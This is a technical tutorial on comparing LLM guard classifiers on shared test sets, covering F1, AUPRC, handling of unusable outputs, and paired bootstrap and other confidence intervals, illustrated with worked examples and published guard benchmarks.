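# Comparing guard models on the same test rows with bootstrap intervals and McNemar's test, and when a difference is decisive

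## Two guard models, one test set: scores, verdicts and metrics

A guard model is a classifier that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or benign. Companies that run chatbots use guards to check users' requests, the chatbot's answers, or both. Well-known guards include Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran thirty-five openly released guards on the same collection of benchmarks.

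A guard benchmark is a set of prompts or responses already labeled harmful or benign. To compare two guards, a researcher runs both on the benchmark and summarizes each guard's answers in one number. The two numbers are often within about a point of each other on a 100-point scale. A gap that small may mean that one guard is better, or it may come from the particular examples in the test set, in which case a different set could have put the other guard ahead. Confidence intervals and significance tests help distinguish these cases, but they use the guards' outputs on each row, so the form of those outputs matters.

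### Scores and verdicts

A guard takes a user's prompt, or a prompt with the response to it. Some guards also take a written policy that lists what counts as harmful. Most return a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category of harm or an explanation. The application uses this output to determine whether to block, refuse or rewrite.

Behind the word there is usually a number. A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a raw value, called a logit. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the small guard that Oblakov and colleagues built, compares the logits of the two label words and turns the difference into a probability:

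P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe")))

This probability is the guard's score. The verdict is a yes-or-no decision made by comparing the score with a chosen threshold, and scores above the threshold count as harmful. Picking the word with the larger logit is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

That value is only a convention. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts but 0.8 for responses, and *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports results at 0.25. The same scores give different verdicts at different thresholds, and the effect can be large. On one set of Russian responses, a search over thresholds raised a summary metric of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's verdicts by 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no change to the model. So a comparison of two guards' verdicts is always a comparison at particular thresholds.

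### From counts to F1

This example uses two invented guards, A and B, and a test set of 1,000 rows, each a prompt with its label. The test set has 200 harmful rows and 800 benign ones, and both guards gave a usable verdict on every row. A guard is right if it flags a harmful prompt or lets a benign one pass.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
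| Harmful rows | 135 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 200 |
| Benign rows | 755 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 800 |

From the table, A catches 135 + 25 = 160 harmful prompts, misses 40 and wrongly flags 25 + 15 = 40 benign ones. B catches 150, misses 50 and wrongly flags 20.

The usual metrics treat "harmful" as the positive class, as do the formulas in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models. A true positive (TP) is a harmful row that the guard flags, a false positive (FP) is a benign row that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful row that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful rows that the guard flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

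Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Guard A's precision and recall are both 160/200, so its F1 is 0.800. Guard B's precision is 150/170 = 0.882 and its recall is 150/200 = 0.750, so its F1 is 300/370 = 0.811. Accuracy, the share of all rows a guard classifies correctly, is (160 + 760)/1,000 = 92% for A and (150 + 780)/1,000 = 93% for B. Below, delta means B's value minus A's, which is 0.011 for F1 and one percentage point for accuracy.

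B scores higher than A on both metrics because it raises twenty fewer false alarms, which more than offsets the ten additional harmful prompts it lets through. The last form of the F1 formula weights misses and false alarms equally, so an operator who is more concerned about misses might reasonably prefer A.

F1 also depends on the share of harmful rows. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share, so its F1 would be 0.333 on the 1,000 rows above and 1 on a set that contains only attacks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.984 for a guard named PromptGuard on one of its test sets, and attributes the score to a bias towards calling everything unsafe.

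### The precision-recall curve

F1 looks at one threshold. The precision-recall curve looks at all of them. Start with the threshold so high that the guard flags nothing, then lower it step by step: more harmful rows come in, so recall rises, and benign rows come in among them, so precision tends to fall. Plotting precision against recall at each step gives the curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A common way to compute the area is to sort the rows by score and add up

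AUPRC = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) × P_k

where P_k and R_k are the precision and recall when the guard flags the k highest-scoring rows. The sum comes to the same thing as averaging the precision at each harmful row. Suppose five prompts have the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first and third are harmful. Precision is 1/1 at the first harmful prompt and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is 0.833.

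AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of a guard's scores would leave its AUPRC unchanged but could greatly lower its F1 at a threshold of 0.5. AUPRC can't be computed for a guard that returns only a word, because it requires scores. For the same reason, the table of counts for A and B is enough to compute their F1 and accuracy but not their AUPRC. A random ranking has an average AUPRC of about the share of harmful rows, which is 0.20 in that test set, so AUPRC values are hard to compare across benchmarks with different shares of harmful rows.

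### Matched rows

A table like the one for A and B needs both guards' outputs for every row of the test set. It is safest to give every item an identifier, store each guard's output under it, and join the two files on that identifier. Joining by position is risky because one skipped row shifts all the rows after it. Each item also needs the same label for both guards. If a benchmark or a guard uses finer grades, the researcher has to reduce them to two classes before scoring, using the same rule for both guards. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, maps non-binary judgments to the benchmark's own labels.

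Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different rows. Oblakov and colleagues used two test programs to score the responses in Aegis-2.0, an English moderation benchmark from Nvidia. One program scored 813 rows and the other 852, and all the extra rows were benign. Precision and F1 from the two programs were therefore computed on different test sets.

A guard may give no usable verdict on some rows because the service times out or the model declines to discuss the prompt. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows outputs in which a guard repeats its label or contradicts itself. Some failures come from the code that reads the output. A search for "safe" also matches "unsafe", so the parser in *Context Over Content* (2026) checks for "unsafe" first. In the experiments behind *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), one guard emitted two line breaks before its verdict, so code that read the label at the first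 position reported a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The fix was to check, on every run, the total probability the model places on the two label words at the position the code reads. A total far from one signals a format failure.

"Refusal" can also mean two things. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which covers the screening of biological designs, "refuse" is an allowed verdict that counts as detecting a hazard. A model that declines to answer the question has given no verdict, and BioFirewall's code stores that case separately.

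The log should include the raw output and the reason for every failure. *EviSafe* (2026) reruns temporary service failures once and merges the results back in, which recovers some rows without giving a guard repeated tries at the rest. The evaluation code in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) treated any WildGuard output without the expected phrase as "not a refusal" and logged nothing further, so nobody can find out how many of those outputs were failures.

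### What dropped rows do to a comparison

Leaving out failed rows is the simplest way to handle them, but it inflates the score of a guard that tends to fail on hard items. Suppose guard B had timed out on 20 of the 50 harmful prompts it misses. On the remaining rows, it would have 150 true positives, 30 misses and 20 false alarms, so its F1 would rise from 0.811 to 300/350 = 0.857 even though it caught no more harmful prompts.

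Dropping the same 20 rows for guard A restores a shared test set but does not remove the bias, because the remaining rows are easier for B than the full set was. If A had caught all 20, losing those true positives lowers its F1 to 0.778 and increases B's lead from 0.011 to 0.079. If A, like B, had missed all 20, its F1 rises to 0.842 and B's lead is 0.015.

Oblakov and colleagues grade each guard only on the rows where it returns a usable verdict. On the Aegis-2.0 responses, two of the fifteen guards in their main table returned no usable verdict on 36 and 39 of the 852 rows. These two rank second and third, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.85. The next guard, graded on all 852 rows, scored 0.84. Across the whole suite, the largest share of a test set dropped was 24.6% (421 of 1,709 rows), and the largest number of rows dropped was 501 of 4,595. They publish the counts and point out that dropping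 rows can raise a score but never lower it, compared with scoring every failure as an error.

Scoring failures as errors is the stricter rule. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, adopts it so that no model gains by abstaining on hard items. A third option for guards is to score a failure by how the deployed system handles it. Some systems let a prompt through when the guard fails, so the failure counts as "benign"; others block the prompt, so it counts as "harmful".

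No single rule for handling unreadable outputs suits every purpose, so it is sensible to compute the result under several. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, did this for a language model that labelled other models' answers as harmful or not, under twelve wordings of its instructions. About 4.6% of its outputs were unreadable. Zhang excluded them, then counted them as safe, then as harmful, and the main conclusions held each time. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates of harmful answers measured for GPT-4.1 was 2.1 percentage points with the unreadable outputs excluded, 2.2 with them counted as safe, and 5.5 with them counted as harmful. A comparison of two guards should at least state how many harmful and how many benign rows were lost for each guard.

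### What the statistics mean

Guard B's F1 of 0.811 is a point estimate, meaning a single best guess from the test rows at the F1 it would have over the whole population of prompts the test set comes from. A point estimate does not measure how far off it may be.

The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary between test sets of the same size from the same source. For an accuracy p on n independent rows, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for guard A is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The actual error can be larger, and the standard error doesn't account for wrong labels or a test set that is very different from the prompts a deployed guard will receive.

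A 95% confidence interval for A's accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 90.3% to 93.7%. If one drew many test sets and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true accuracy, because the theory treats that accuracy as a fixed number, which the interval either contains or does not. The interval also gives no information about B's accuracy or delta. An interval for delta should use the fact that both guards labelled the same rows. Williams (2026) explains in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* that this generally helps because some test cases are hard for every model, and taking differences row by row removes that shared variation.

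A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the two guards have the same error rate in the population. Williams repeats the American Statistical Association's warnings that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure how large or important a difference is. With enough rows, a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value. A large p-value also does not prove that two guards are equal. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested 30 pairs of models, and 29 of them gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The remaining pair, PromptGuard and a classifier named Mamba-GPU, gave 0.076 on the test set where PromptGuard flags nearly everything. That difference is not significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the two models may still differ.

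### LLaDA-Guard and current practice

Many guard papers report point estimates alone. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which computes its score from log-likelihoods instead of asking the model for a label. It hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe, and then when told that it is safe. The score is the first log-likelihood minus the second. A positive score means "unsafe", which again corresponds to a probability above 0.5.

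They tested it on seven benchmarks held out of training. Six contain both harmful and benign rows, and for these they report AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, so they report accuracy. The main claims are based on averages and average rank. LLaDA-Guard has the highest average F1, 84.91 against 84.83 for WildGuard, while Qwen3Guard's 8B version has the highest average AUPRC, 94.06 against 92.66.

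The lead over WildGuard is 0.08 points, and the individual benchmarks look nothing like a near tie:

| Benchmark | LLaDA-Guard F1 | WildGuard F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 77.55 | 70.60 | +6.95 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.13 | 72.58 | +2.55 |
| XSTest | 88.77 | 94.55 | −5.78 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.01 | 92.41 | +0.60 |
| BeaverTails | 82.19 | 84.09 | −1.90 |
| XSTest-Response | 92.81 | 94.74 | −1.93 |

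Each guard wins three benchmarks. Gains and losses of up to seven points cancel in the average difference, and leaving out almost any one benchmark would change it by far more than 0.08. Average rank ignores the size of each gap. LLaDA-Guard's first place on PKU-SafeRLHF counts in full, although its lead is 0.60 points on a subsample of 1,000 prompt-response pairs, which Lek and colleagues drew to save computing time. Another subsample would have given somewhat different scores. The comparison also depends on the metric. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B ranks prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an AUPRC of 89.79 against 84.52, but does much worse at the 0.5 threshold, with an F1 of 68.87 against 77.55.

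Some gaps in the paper are wider. On PHTest, LLaDA-Guard classifies 87.92% of the harmless prompts correctly, and WildGuard 77.03%. The paper gives no confidence interval, standard error or significance test for any difference between guards, so readers have no measure of uncertainty for either this eleven-point gap or the gap of 0.08.

Some evaluations do report an interval for the difference between two guards. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, gives a 95% interval for each pair of guards. It uses a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test rows many times and scores both guards on the same resampled rows. GPT 5.1 is 3.1 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the interval extends about 6.2 points to either side, so the data are also compatible with Claude leading by about three points.

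## How a paired bootstrap interval for a difference is built

Guard B is one percentage point more accurate than guard A on the 1,000 rows of the running example. On another 1,000 rows from the same source, the gap would be larger or smaller, or A might lead. The most direct way to measure this variation would be to collect many test sets of that size and compute delta on each, but that is usually too expensive. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, instead treats the existing test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it.

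### The algorithm

The researcher needs the label and both guards' outputs for each of the n matched rows. This section uses R for the number of repetitions instead of the usual B, because B is the name of a guard.

1. Compute the metric for each guard on the original rows and subtract A's value from B's. This is delta.
2. Draw n row numbers at random with replacement, so that some rows come up several times and others not at all.
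3. Compute both guards' metrics on those same drawn rows, counting a row twice if it came up twice.
4. Store B's value minus A's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 R times.
6. Sort the R stored differences and read off the interval. In the simplest version, a 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

For accuracy, only the discordant rows affect delta. In the running example, B alone is right on 40 rows and A alone is right on 30. One resample might contain 36 draws from B's 40 rows and 33 from A's 30, which gives a delta of 0.003. Another might contain 47 and 28, which gives 0.019. Over 10,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the deltas lie between about −0.006 and +0.026.

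The estimate to report with this interval is 0.010, the delta on the original data. *Comparison & confidence intervals*, from the documentation for the Python package eval-toolkit, lists reporting the mean of the resamples instead as a common mistake. The two are almost identical for accuracy but can differ for F1 or AUPRC, which aren't simple averages over rows. If the resamples averaged 0.014, resampling would have raised the delta by 0.004, which suggests that the original delta is also about 0.004 too high. Reporting 0.014 would double that error to about 0.008.

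### Why both guards need the same drawn rows

The variance of a difference is

Var(delta) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Var(A) and Var(B) describe how much each guard's metric varies from one test set to another, and Cov(A, B) is their covariance. The covariance is positive if a test set that is easy for one guard tends to be easy for the other. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, uses the same identity to argue for comparing two models trained from the same random seed.

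In the running example, whether A is right on a row is a 0-or-1 variable with variance 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. For B the variance is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651. If the guards' errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.92 × 0.93 = 85.6% of rows. They are both right on 89.0%, and the excess of 0.0344 is the covariance. The variance of the row-by-row difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, or 0.0736 + 0.0651 − 0.0688 = 0.0699. Dividing by 1,000 rows and taking the square root gives the standard error of delta.

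| | Standard error of delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.0084 | −0.006 to +0.026 |
| Pairing ignored | 0.0118 | −0.013 to +0.033 |

Without pairing, it would take nearly 2,000 rows per guard to reach a standard error of 0.0084.

Drawing separate rows for each guard loses the covariance, so the bootstrap returns the wider interval. It is easy to make this mistake by running a single-guard bootstrap twice and subtracting the results. Using the same random seed for both runs fixes it only if the two files list the rows in the same order. It is safer to draw one set of row numbers and apply it to both guards, as the paired function in eval-toolkit does.

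Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. If one guard tends to catch what the other misses, the covariance of their errors can be negative, which makes the paired interval wider than the unpaired one. The paired interval is still the right one to use, because the guards' errors would be negatively correlated on a new test set too.

### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The interval in step 6 is the percentile interval. It uses the resampled deltas as they are, so a long right tail in the deltas extends the interval further to the right.

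The basic interval, also called the pivotal interval, mirrors the percentiles around the original delta:

lower end = 2 × delta − 97.5th percentile

upper end = 2 × delta − 2.5th percentile

The basic interval assumes that resampled deltas differ from the original delta in the same way that the original delta differs from the true one. If resampled deltas often overshoot the original by a lot, the original may have overshot the truth by a lot, so the interval should extend further down. Suppose delta is 0.010 and the two percentiles of the resampled deltas are −0.004 and +0.034. The percentile interval is then −0.004 to +0.034, and the basic interval is −0.014 to +0.024. Both use the same resamples, but the percentile interval extends further above delta than below it, while the basic interval does the reverse.

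Efron published the bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, in 1987, and his 1993 textbook with Robert Tibshirani, *An Introduction to the Bootstrap*, recommends it. It also reads off percentiles of the resampled deltas, but it adjusts which ones. One adjustment corrects for bias:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled deltas below the original delta)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so z₀ is zero when exactly half of the resampled deltas fall below the original. The other adjustment is the acceleration a, which corrects for skewness and for a standard error that changes with the true value. To compute it, the researcher leaves out each row in turn and recalculates delta. If dᵢ is the delta without row i, and m is the mean of all the dᵢ, then

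a = Σ(m − dᵢ)³ / (6 × [Σ(m − dᵢ)²]^1.5)

The 95% interval then uses these two percentiles in place of the 2.5th and 97.5th:

lower percentile = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

upper percentile = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)))

If z₀ and a are both zero, the BCa interval is the same as the percentile interval. If 55% of the resampled deltas fall below the original and a is 0.03, then z₀ is 0.126 and BCa uses the 5.3rd and 99.1st percentiles, so both ends of the interval move up.

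In theory, BCa's coverage error shrinks faster with more data than that of the standard interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. According to *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (Efron and Narasimhan, 2021), the gap between claimed and actual coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for the standard interval and to 1/n for BCa. Quadrupling the number of rows would therefore halve the standard interval's coverage error and cut BCa's to a quarter. These rates describe what happens as test sets grow, and they do not guarantee that BCa is accurate at any particular size.

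For accuracy in the running example, all three intervals agree to within about 0.001. The distribution of resampled deltas is nearly symmetric, and a is only 0.002. z₀ is still about −0.06, because the usual formula counts only resamples strictly below the original delta, and nearly 5% tie with it exactly since accuracy moves in steps of 0.001. MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* describes a correction to that formula, and counting half of the ties as below the original delta also brings z₀ to about zero.

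The three intervals differ when the resampled deltas are skewed or off-center. This typically happens when there are few harmful rows, few discordant rows, or a guard with a near-perfect score, where ties and ceilings cause further problems for AUPRC. If one interval includes zero and another excludes it, the data don't settle which guard is better. The researcher should choose the type of interval before seeing the results, since they may otherwise be tempted to report whichever one excludes zero.

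### What the number of resamples controls

With a larger R, the ends of the interval vary less between runs. In the running example, each end has a random error of about 0.0007 with 1,000 resamples and about 0.0002 with 10,000. The interval is about 0.033 wide in both cases because its width depends on the test rows, so more resamples can't compensate for a small test set.

In an extreme case, Du trained pairs of models from three random seeds and bootstrapped the three differences in test accuracy. Three values can produce only ten distinct resamples, ignoring order, however many the computer draws. Every resampled mean must fall within the range of the three observed differences.

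BCa usually needs more resamples than the percentile interval because its adjustments can move an endpoint to a more extreme percentile. With 1,000 resamples, the 97.5th percentile has 25 values above it and the 99.1st has only nine. NIST's *bootBCa manual* advises against BCa unless the number of resamples is large. Since the guards' outputs are already on disk, 10,000 resamples usually take little compute compared with running the guards.

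### A p-value from the same resamples

The stored differences also give a two-sided p-value, based on how often they fall on either side of zero:

p = 2 × min(1 + number of resampled deltas ≤ 0, 1 + number of resampled deltas ≥ 0) / (R + 1)

If the formula gives more than 1, the p-value is 1. The added 1s prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite number of resamples could justify. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible value is 2/1,001, or about 0.002.

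In the running example, about 1,280 of 10,000 resampled deltas would be zero or negative, so p is about 0.26. About 230 of them are exactly zero and count on both sides, which makes the p-value slightly larger than it would be without ties.

This p-value adds little to the percentile interval. It falls below 0.05 in nearly the same cases in which the 95% interval excludes zero, and it has the same weaknesses. It also doesn't simulate equally good guards, because the resamples center on the observed delta. A permutation test does simulate them. Du randomly flips the signs of the observed differences and counts how often the flipped data's mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean, again adding one to both the count and the number of permutations.

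The two approaches can give very different results when there is little data. In one of Du's experiments, a modified text classifier beat the original by an average of 1.03 points over three seeds, with a BCa interval of 0.76 to 1.20. The permutation p-value was 0.24. Three differences have only eight patterns of signs, so a two-sided p-value can't go much below 2/8 even if all three differences favor the same model. A sign-based bootstrap p-value would have been close to zero, because no resample of three positive numbers has a negative mean.

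### Resampling all rows or resampling within classes

The algorithm above draws from all 1,000 rows at once, so the number of harmful rows varies. In the running example, that number would be between about 175 and 225 in 95% of resamples. The alternative is to draw 200 rows from the 200 harmful ones and, separately, 800 from the 800 benign ones, so that every resample has the same class balance as the original test set.

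Resampling all rows estimates how delta would vary if someone collected another 1,000 prompts from the same source, with the share of harmful prompts left to chance. Resampling within classes estimates how delta would vary if the new set had exactly 200 harmful and 800 benign prompts. The resampling should match how the benchmark was built, drawing from all rows if its builders sampled user traffic and labeled it afterwards, and within classes if they set a quota for each class.

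For accuracy in the running example, the choice hardly matters, since the standard error is 0.0084 when resampling all rows together and 0.0083 when resampling within classes. It can matter more for F1 and AUPRC, which depend directly on the share of harmful rows, and for sets with few harmful rows. If a set of 100 rows has only 3 harmful ones, about 5% of ordinary resamples contain no harmful rows, so recall is undefined on them. Resampling within classes avoids this problem, but three harmful rows are still far too few to estimate recall well.

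Neither method estimates the difference in accuracy at a different share of harmful prompts. B's accuracy is 5 percentage points lower than A's on harmful rows and 2.5 points higher on benign ones. B's overall accuracy is therefore higher when fewer than a third of prompts are harmful, and A's is higher above that. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, B would be about 2.4 points more accurate. To get an interval for that figure, the researcher can resample harmful and benign rows separately and weight the two classes by their expected shares in use.

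### Coverage in small test sets

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value over repeated test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured coverage by simulating evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, in which they knew the models' true accuracy. They mainly tested the standard interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a roughly normal distribution. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single model contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value less often than they should, even with 10,000 resamples each.

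Bowyer and colleagues then simulated two models answering the same questions, usually with positively correlated results. At small sample sizes, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference fell well short of their stated coverage, as did bootstrap intervals for a single model's F1. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution over the possible accuracies and came close to their stated coverage in these simulations. They deliberately don't name a number of rows above which the standard interval becomes safe.

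Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods while building evalstats, a Python package for analyzing AI evaluations. He used synthetic data and also small samples from real benchmark results, with the difference on the full benchmark as the truth. For paired right-or-wrong outcomes, the 95% intervals had this coverage:

| Interval | Synthetic, 15 rows | Synthetic, 100 rows | Real, 15 rows | Real, 100 rows |
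|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 rows. The real data support that advice at 15 rows, but at 100 rows both bootstrap intervals do about as well as they should. The synthetic results are worse partly because he included very lopsided cases, such as one where the first model alone is right on 8% of items and the second is never right alone. Two strong guards might produce results like that on an easy benchmark.

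BCa does worse than the simpler percentile interval in all four columns, although it is eval-toolkit's default and its recommended choice for nearly all machine-learning evaluations. This is probably because a difference in accuracy on a few dozen rows can take only a few values, which makes BCa's bias and skewness corrections unreliable. On synthetic data with continuous scores, both intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time at 100 rows.

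The underlying problem is too few discordant rows. If two guards disagree on 1% of prompts, more than a third of 100-row test sets will contain no disagreements. Every resample then gives a delta of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. The Bonett–Price interval avoids this by adding one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of rows, then applying the standard formula. With no disagreements in 100 rows, it extends 2.7 percentage points either side of zero. In the running example, with 70 discordant rows, it runs from −0.0066 to +0.0266, almost the same as the paired interval above.

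For small paired comparisons, Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price to the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues. In the worst of his synthetic scenarios, Bonett–Price intervals contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and they are much faster to compute. But Bonett–Price works only for differences in accuracy or another proportion. Arawjo did not test F1, and Bowyer and colleagues tested F1 only for one model at a time, so neither set of simulations shows how often a paired interval would contain the true difference in F1 or AUPRC.

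### What the intervals in OSGuard permit

*OSGuard* has 324 items, each an action that a computer-use agent proposes to take. The guard must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the user's task, or unsafe. The comparison includes three general-purpose models prompted to act as guards and DeAction, a dedicated guard that here runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The intervals come from 10,000 paired resamples of individual items.

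| Guards compared | Difference in accuracy (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview minus GPT 5.1 | +16.6 ± 5.9 | +10.7 to +22.5 |
| GPT 5.1 minus Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.1 ± 6.2 | −3.1 to +9.3 |
| GPT 5.1 minus DeAction | +5.3 ± 7.1 | −1.8 to +12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 minus DeAction | +2.2 ± 5.6 | −3.4 to +7.8 |

The number after "±" is half the width of the interval. The endpoints in the last column are approximate because the paper does not specify the type of bootstrap interval and gives only the half-width, which hides any asymmetry.

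Pairing narrows the interval for the difference between GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their individual accuracies are 63.3 ± 5.2% and 60.2 ± 5.4%. Treating them as independent would give the difference a half-width of √(5.2² + 5.4²) = 7.5 points, compared with 6.2 when paired. Of the three undecided pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeAction have the narrowest interval. Both run on the same model, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

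The first row of the table supports the claim that Gemini is more accurate than GPT 5.1 on items like these, probably by more than ten points. The second row doesn't show whether GPT 5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more accurate, although GPT 5.1 could be as much as nine points ahead. For an undecided pair, it is useful to report the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a comparison would have an 80% chance of finding significant. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly nine points for this pair and 2.3 points for accuracy in the running example.

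The restriction to "items like these" matters even for Gemini's large lead. OSGuard's items come from four sources, and resampling individual items keeps the mix of sources roughly constant. One source consists of 58 actions from tasks whose environment the researchers had altered so that a convenient shortcut became unsafe. GPT 5.1 was right on 56.9% of these and Gemini on 50.0%, a difference of four items, which is too few to conclude that GPT 5.1 is better at them. But Gemini's lead could be much smaller, or disappear, on a benchmark made up mostly of such actions, and the interval of 10.7 to 22.5 points does not account for that.

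## Intervals for a difference in AUPRC

The paired bootstrap works the same way for AUPRC as for accuracy. But accuracy is a simple average over rows, while a harmful row's contribution to AUPRC depends on every row ranked above it, so dropping or duplicating one row can change what many others contribute. Tied scores and the share of harmful rows also affect AUPRC.

### Two rankings of eight rows

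The sum given earlier for AUPRC, Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) × P_k, is the step-wise version, average precision. If no rows have tied scores, it is the mean of the precisions at the harmful rows. If some do, rows with the same score form a single step, so k runs over the distinct scores instead of the individual rows. A common Python function for this sum is scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*.

Take a tiny test set with three harmful rows (h1 to h3) and five benign ones (b1 to b5). From highest score to lowest, the guards rank them as follows:

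Guard A: h1 b1 h2 b2 b3 h3 b4 b5

Guard B: h1 h2 b1 b2 b3 b4 h3 b5

| | Precision at h1 | Precision at h2 | Precision at h3 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 1/1 | 2/3 | 3/6 | 0.722 |
| Guard B | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/7 | 0.810 |

Before rounding, the delta is +0.087. B leads because it ranks h2 above b1, although A ranks h3 above b4. Each guard orders 11 of the 15 harmful-benign pairs correctly, so they tie at 0.733 on the area under the ROC curve, which counts all pairs equally. AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. An operator who wants to catch all three harmful rows would prefer A, because it raises three false alarms and B raises four.

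The two metrics can disagree far more than this. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, constructed two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples. The first has a lower ROC area than the second (0.813 against 0.875) but a much higher AUPRC (0.514 against 0.038).

Suppose a bootstrap resample contains h1 once, h3 twice, h2 not at all and every benign row once. The two copies of h3 have the same score, so they cross the threshold together and recall jumps from 1/3 to 1. A's AUPRC is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/6 = 0.667, and B's is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/7 = 0.619. The delta is −0.048. B no longer leads because its lead depended on h2, which this resample omits.

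Code that counts the two copies of h3 one at a time gets different values. For A, the precision is 2/5 at the first copy and 3/6 at the second, which gives an AUPRC of 0.633. B's AUPRC falls to 0.587. The delta barely changes, from −0.048 to −0.046, but both AUPRCs are about 0.03 too low. This mistake is easy to miss because the original rows may have no ties, while almost every resample has duplicates.

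### Steps and straight lines

Some programs compute AUPRC by joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and adding up the trapezoids underneath. Davis and Goadrich explain why this is wrong. To get a recall between those at two thresholds, one can flag a random fraction of the rows that score between them. True positives and false positives then rise in a fixed proportion, but precision, the share of flagged rows that are true positives, generally does not change linearly with recall.

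In their example, again with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one threshold gives 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and the next gives 10 true and 30 false. Between the two thresholds, each additional true positive adds five false positives. At 6 true positives there are therefore 10 false positives and precision is 0.375, whereas a straight line between the precisions at the two thresholds, 0.50 and 0.25, would give 0.45.

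The error is greatest when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich also consider a curve with a single point at recall 0.02 and precision 1, on a set with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.50. The correct interpolation gives 0.031, and the step-wise sum gives about 0.028.

Linear interpolation inflates the AUPRC of a guard with few distinct scores, because its precision-recall curve has few points. In *Stepping away from linear interpolation*, Dingwall showed that scikit-learn's earlier implementation, which used this method, systematically favored such models when negatives outnumbered positives. scikit-learn now uses the step-wise sum and warns that the trapezoidal rule can be too optimistic.

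The trapezoidal rule isn't always optimistic, though. If every row has its own score, each harmful row raises precision or leaves it at 1. The step-wise sum uses the precision after the rise, and the trapezoid averages it with the lower value before. Other programs keep only the highest precision at each level of recall and join those points, which does inflate the area. The eight rows show all three results:

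| Estimator | Guard A | Guard B | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise | 0.722 | 0.810 | +0.087 |
| Lines through every point | 0.678 | 0.794 | +0.116 |
| Lines through the highest precision at each recall | 0.806 | 0.905 | +0.099 |

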